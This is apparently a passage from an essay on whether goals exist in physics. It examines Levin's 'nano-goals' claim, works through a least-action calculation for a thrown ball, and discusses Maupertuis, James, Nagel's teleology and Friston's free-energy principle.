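Attributing goals can mislead researchers if they choose the wrong level. Bourrat and Barron recall that biologists once thought a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which made it harder to see that the workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s, critics of the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards similarly complained that explaining behaviour as being for the good of the group ignored what was happening to individuals. As with the coloured numbers in the sorted lists, a researcher can guard against this mistake by finding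 a case where the rival goals would lead to different results, such as the ring of enlarged cells.

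## Whether physics itself contains goals

Most accounts that attribute goals to cells or tissues stop well above the level of physics, but Levin's does not. On the Levin Lab page, he attributes "nano-goals" to bowling balls "because they follow least-action laws". Such goals would make it false that the most basic parts of living things have none.

### From an egg to a person

Levin also has an argument that doesn't depend on physics. If a single cell has goals, then a little bag of chemicals has goals. If it doesn't, then each of us began as a fertilised egg without goals, and anyone who believes this has to say when in development goals appeared. Levin thinks nobody will find a stage that has goals while the stage just before it has none. He makes the same argument about evolution, where an unbroken chain of parents and offspring links us to the earliest microbes.

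The egg is an easy case because it is a cell that keeps its acidity steady, so it already has a goal in the minimal sense. To extend his argument to the ball, Levin also has to apply it to chemicals simpler than any cell, which regulate nothing.

At that point he faces the problem of the filling bath, where the water rises smoothly from nothing. The same can happen when the boundary is vague. A city can grow from a farm without becoming a city in any particular year, but the empty field before the farm was not a city to any degree.

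Error correction can also increase gradually from zero. Suppose that opening a window would make a room 10 degrees colder if the heater didn't respond, and that the heater makes up k degrees for every degree the room is below its set point. The room then settles 10/(1 + k) degrees below the set point, which is 1 degree if k is 9, 5 degrees if k is 1, and the full 10 degrees if k is 0. An engineer could lower k smoothly from 9 to 0 and the goal would not suddenly vanish at any point, even though the heater corrects nothing when k is 0.

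Someone who denies that simple chemicals have goals has to explain how feedback arises, but doesn't have to say when goals first appeared. Levin's argument works better against anyone who insists on a sharp boundary between things with goals and things without them.

### The path of a thrown ball

Newton's law gives a ball's motion moment by moment, because the force on the ball now determines its acceleration now. The principle of least action compares whole paths between a fixed start and a fixed finish. For each path, a physicist takes the kinetic energy T (the energy of motion) minus the potential energy V (here, the energy of height) and adds up the difference over the whole flight:

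S = ∫(T − V) dt

The total, S, is the action. In simple cases, the ball takes the path with the lowest action.

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and it returns to the hand after 2 seconds. Ignore the air, and let gravity accelerate the ball downwards at 10 metres per second squared. One family of possible paths is

x = a·t(2 − t)

where x is the height above the hand and t is the time. Every path in this family starts and ends in the hand at the right times, and a is the greatest height, which the ball reaches after 1 second.

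The ball's velocity on such a path is a(2 − 2t), so its kinetic energy is ½a²(2 − 2t)², which adds up to (4/3)a² over the flight. Its potential energy is 10a·t(2 − t), which adds up to (40/3)a. The action is therefore

S = (4/3)a² − (40/3)a

| Greatest height a, in metres | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action S | 0 | −32 | −33.3 | −32 | 0 |

The action is lowest at a = 5. Newton's law gives the same answer with less work. The acceleration on these paths is −2a, and gravity makes it −10, so a = 5.

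The physicist Richard Feynman explained the balance in *A special lecture* (1963). Going high lowers the action, because the ball then spends time where its potential energy is large. But the ball must go up and come back in a fixed time, so going too high takes too much speed, and the extra kinetic energy raises the action.

No path of another shape has a smaller action. Let η(t) be the difference between some other path and the one with a = 5, so that η is zero at both ends. The terms that contain η only once cancel because the acceleration on the true path is −10. The other path's action is therefore larger by ∫½(dη/dt)² dt, which can't be negative.

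### An old argument for purpose in physics

The idea that least action reveals a purpose goes back to the French scholar Pierre Maupertuis, who claimed in 1744 that action was a resource that nature used as little of as possible. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this view failed for mathematical reasons, not because of experiments or general objections to purpose. Maupertuis needed action to be a real resource, nature always to minimise it, and the rule to cover every physical process, but he and his ally Leonhard Euler could not satisfy all three requirements together.

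Despite the principle of least action, light reflecting from a concave mirror can take the path with the most action of any nearby path. A balanced lever doesn't move, so its action is zero however it is arranged, and Maupertuis had to write a different version of the principle for such cases. Euler eventually claimed that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself", but the difference would matter if nature were economizing on action.

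The modern formula, which differs from Maupertuis's, doesn't give the flight a fixed amount of action either. If the thrower measures height from a cellar floor 2 metres below the hand instead of from the hand, the potential energy is 20 joules greater throughout the flight, and the action of every path falls by 40 joule-seconds. The best path is still the same, but there is no fact about how much action the ball used.

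### Why the ball has no goal

The return to the hand looks like a goal because the calculation starts from it, but the physicist puts it there. *Principle of Least Action Interactive* (Taylor and Tuleja, 2003) makes this explicit in a similar example, where "we demand" that an apple return to the hand after 3 seconds. With g = 10, the launch speed must then be 15 metres per second and the greatest height 11.25 metres. In a real throw, the arm sets the launch speed, which determines the time of return. The start and finish also have the same role in the calculation, so if fixing the end point made the catch a goal, fixing the starting point would make the launch a goal too.

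Hitting the ball is a better test. Suppose someone knocks it downwards at 5 metres per second when it reaches the top. It gets back to the hand after 1.62 seconds instead of 2, and nothing in its motion corrects for the difference. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea look for "persistence", a tendency to return to a trajectory after a knock, and the ball has none. Its path after the knock still has the least action between its new end points. The ball would also obey the least-action principle if it landed on the roof, so obeying the principle can't be evidence that it had the hand as its goal.

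Physicists require only that the action be stationary, which means that a very small change to the path barely changes the action. Both minimums and maximums are stationary, so this requirement doesn't support a defender who replies that the goal is low action itself, wherever the ball lands.

A weight hanging at rest on a spring stays still even when moving would give a lower action. If its mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1, the action is ∫½(v² − x²) dt, where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. Staying still for 4 seconds gives an action of 0, while swinging out and back once, along x = sin(πt/4), would give −0.38. Swinging four times as fast would give 8.87, so staying still doesn't maximize the action either.

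Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, adds that low action would be a strange goal, because it is a feature of the ball's whole history, not a state the ball could reach. He still thinks the principle may explain something. It survived when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's law, so it may constrain what the laws of motion can be, like the conservation of energy, which physicists don't usually treat as a goal.

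That survival provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because physicists changed the formula for the action. As Feynman explained, they find the right action for each kind of system by trial and error, just as they find laws of motion. The action and the laws of motion predict the same flight for a ball, so no measurement of the flight could be evidence for a purpose over a force.

Quantum theory offers another explanation that doesn't involve purpose. In Feynman's version, a physicist represents every possible path by an arrow, like the hand of a clock. The arrow's angle is S/ħ, where S is the path's action and ħ is a tiny constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Near the path with stationary action, the arrows point almost the same way and add up, while elsewhere they point in all directions and cancel. In the family of paths above, an arrow points opposite to the stationary path's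 arrow when the greatest height differs from 5 metres by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about a hundredth of the width of a proton.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that the quantum calculation finally defeats the idea that the ball's motion has a purpose. Glick disagrees, partly because the paths are not physical waves, so their cancelling is not an ordinary mechanism. He seems right that the calculation doesn't disprove a purpose, but the ball's motion gave no reason to believe in one.

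### Filings, bubbles and a headless frog

Levin's roller coaster example relies on a different idea, that following an energy gradient is the simplest kind of goal. But after a car rolls down one hill, it coasts up the next if that hill is lower, and the engineer relies on the climb as well as the descent. If going down were the car's goal, it would be failing at that goal whenever it climbed.

Friction brings a marble in a bowl to rest at the bottom. Without friction, the marble would roll back and forth forever, moving fastest at the bottom. The principle of least action, in its simple form, doesn't cover friction. It can cover the individual atoms of the marble, the bowl and the air, but then the marble settles because energy spreads among a huge number of atoms. So settling at the bottom, the marble's only goal in the minimal sense, doesn't come from least action.

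In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it gets them to the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo can vary his path to reach a fixed end. In James's second example, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, though a short trip down and around the rim would free them. A frog under the same jar explores until it finds the way out.

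A headless frog can reach the same result by different means. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses its left foot instead. James took this choice of means as the mark of a mind, which is a stricter standard than the minimal sense of a goal. A thermostat fails James's standard because it has no other way to warm the room if its heater breaks down.

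The thrown ball belongs in the same group as the filings, but other physical things are harder to classify. A stream blocked by a fallen tree may pool behind it, rise, and flow over or around it. The stream then reaches the valley by a new path, although nothing in the water detects the tree.

### Goals as a matter of degree

Cases like the stream support Levin's reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees. He rates a bowling ball lower than an animal, claiming only that the ball's score is "not 0". To predict what a ball on a hillside will do, he says, an observer studies the hillside, but to predict what a mouse will do there, the observer also needs to know how the mouse perceives the hillside.

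We could measure how goal-directed a system is by counting the kinds of disturbance it recovers from. The frog would score high, a thermostat lower and a marble in a bowl lower still. This scale is reasonable, but the thrown ball would score zero because it doesn't recover from any disturbance.

A hydrogen atom is a harder case for the standard picture. If light lifts its electron to a higher energy, the atom usually drops back to its lowest energy within a tiny fraction of a second and gives off light. The atom tends to return to this state after a disturbance, so the state meets the minimal definition of a goal as well as the marble's does. Anyone who accepts that the marble has a goal should accept that even a single atom has one.

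A defender of the bottom claim can avoid this by requiring feedback control for goal-directedness, which rules out both the atom and the marble. But that is a choice about which systems to group together, and no experiment on hydrogen could settle it, because both sides expect the atom to emit the same light.

### Laws that favour an outcome

Some philosophers have proposed that physics contains goals that affect what happens. The best known is Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, who discussed the marble), who made his case in the 2012 book *Mind and Cosmos*. He thought that life, consciousness and reason were too remarkable to be accidental by-products of physical law, but he didn't believe that a god had intervened. William Carroll, who writes on theology and science, reports that Nagel called his alternative "nonpurposive teleology". On this view, nature has a direction that nobody intended.

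The idea that physics itself contains goals is a claim about the world only if some later states have "a significantly higher probability than is entailed by the laws of physics ...". The physicist Sean Carroll quotes this condition in a post that shares the title of the book *Mind and Cosmos*. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan had already considered what such a law could look like. It would raise the probability of whichever steps led faster to a certain outcome.

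Suppose that a chain of molecules can grow in two ways at each step, and that ordinary chemistry makes both equally likely. A law that favoured life might raise the chance of the useful step from 0.50 to 0.51. Over 1,000 steps, that would make a chain of only useful steps about 400 million times as likely, since (0.51/0.50)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸. A bias too small to notice in a few trials could therefore matter a great deal to the origin of life. A careful chemist could still detect it, because in 22,500 single steps a shift of 0.01 is three times the typical random error.

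Finding a bias would not be enough, because an overlooked force could also cause one. The chemist would need to compare the same step in two flasks, with the same molecules and immediate surroundings. In the first flask, the step would lead towards a self-copying molecule. In the second, it would lead to a dead end, because the flask lacked an ingredient that was needed much later and had no effect on the present step. Ordinary chemistry predicts the same rate in both flasks, while a law directed at the outcome predicts a higher rate in the first. Chemists study the same reactions in many different settings, and they know of none that speeds up because of what its product might later become.

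Other evidence offered for Nagel's view doesn't favor it over ordinary physics. The science writer Michael Chorost defended Nagel by citing scientists who think that life arises from geochemistry almost inevitably. Miller (2013), in *Thomas Nagel and Natural Teleology*, answers that showing life was bound to develop doesn't show that its development had an aim. If physics alone makes life likely, that might even count against Nagel, because no teleological law is needed to make it likely. Nagel has a better case if physics makes life very unlikely, but nobody knows the probability well enough to say whether it does.

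In *Teleology*, Tugby places goals in the nature of things instead of in extra laws. He argues that goal-directedness is real and can't be reduced to anything else, and he grounds many cases of it in "powers". Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve in water, and this power seems to point towards dissolving even if the salt never gets wet. If the most basic particles have powers, something at the lowest level points towards an outcome. But the salt doesn't correct for anything that keeps it dry, so this is not a goal in the minimal sense. Physicists would predict the same behaviour from salt with or without Tugby's theory, so the case for it has to come from philosophy, for instance by showing that it makes better sense of what a law of nature is.

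### The free-energy principle

Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the usual pyramid of sciences, with physics at the bottom and psychology at the top, is upside down. He puts the science of behaviour at the bottom and treats physics as the study of systems that simple, low-agency models can describe. Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the most developed mathematics for describing physical things and minds in the same terms. Friston, a neuroscientist, advised Levin's team about the sorting lists.

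The principle starts from the fact that anything that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. The "surprisal" of an observation o is −log P(o), so rare observations have high surprisal. If 90 per cent of a person's temperature readings are near 37 °C and 1 per cent are near 40 °C, a reading near 37 °C has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and one near 40 °C has 6.6 bits. Keeping surprisal low therefore means keeping a normal temperature.

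An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. Friston's theory therefore uses a quantity that is easier to calculate:

F = −log P(o) + D

Here D measures how far the organism's estimate of the causes is from the best estimate its model would allow. D is never negative, so the free energy F is never lower than the surprisal. An organism can reduce F by improving its estimate, for example when a hot animal registers that it is hot. It can also change what it senses by acting, for example by moving into the shade.

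Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) connect this to the thrown ball. They derive a principle of least action for "particles", meaning anything with internal states, an outside world, and a boundary between the two. They write that the principle can be used "to emulate the behaviour" of such particles, which is a weaker claim than saying the particles have goals.

Critics object that the principle describes too many things. A cup of tea left in a room at 20 °C spends nearly all its time at 20 °C, so cooling brings it to a state of low surprisal. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and a dead animal that cools to a predictable temperature also reach such states. If all of these count as reducing surprisal, the description doesn't distinguish a system that corrects errors from one that merely settles into equilibrium.

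Some supporters of the free-energy principle accept the example of the tea but reserve full goals for systems whose models cover the future consequences of their own actions. By this added condition, a person can have goals and the weather can't. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from the added condition, so the free-energy principle alone gives no reason to think that physics contains goals.

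The condition does lead to predictions about animals. On this theory, a planner weighs the expected drawbacks of an action against the information it expects to gain. Suppose a mouse can choose between two arms of a maze, only one of which holds food, and a sign in a third arm shows which. A mouse that plans this way should visit the sign first when it doesn't know where the food is, and skip the sign once it does. A mouse that only repeats whatever led to food before should keep visiting the sign for some time. If mice behaved like planners, that would support the theory as an account of mice. To support goals in physics, someone would have to find something as simple as an atom that also gave up an immediate result for a later one.
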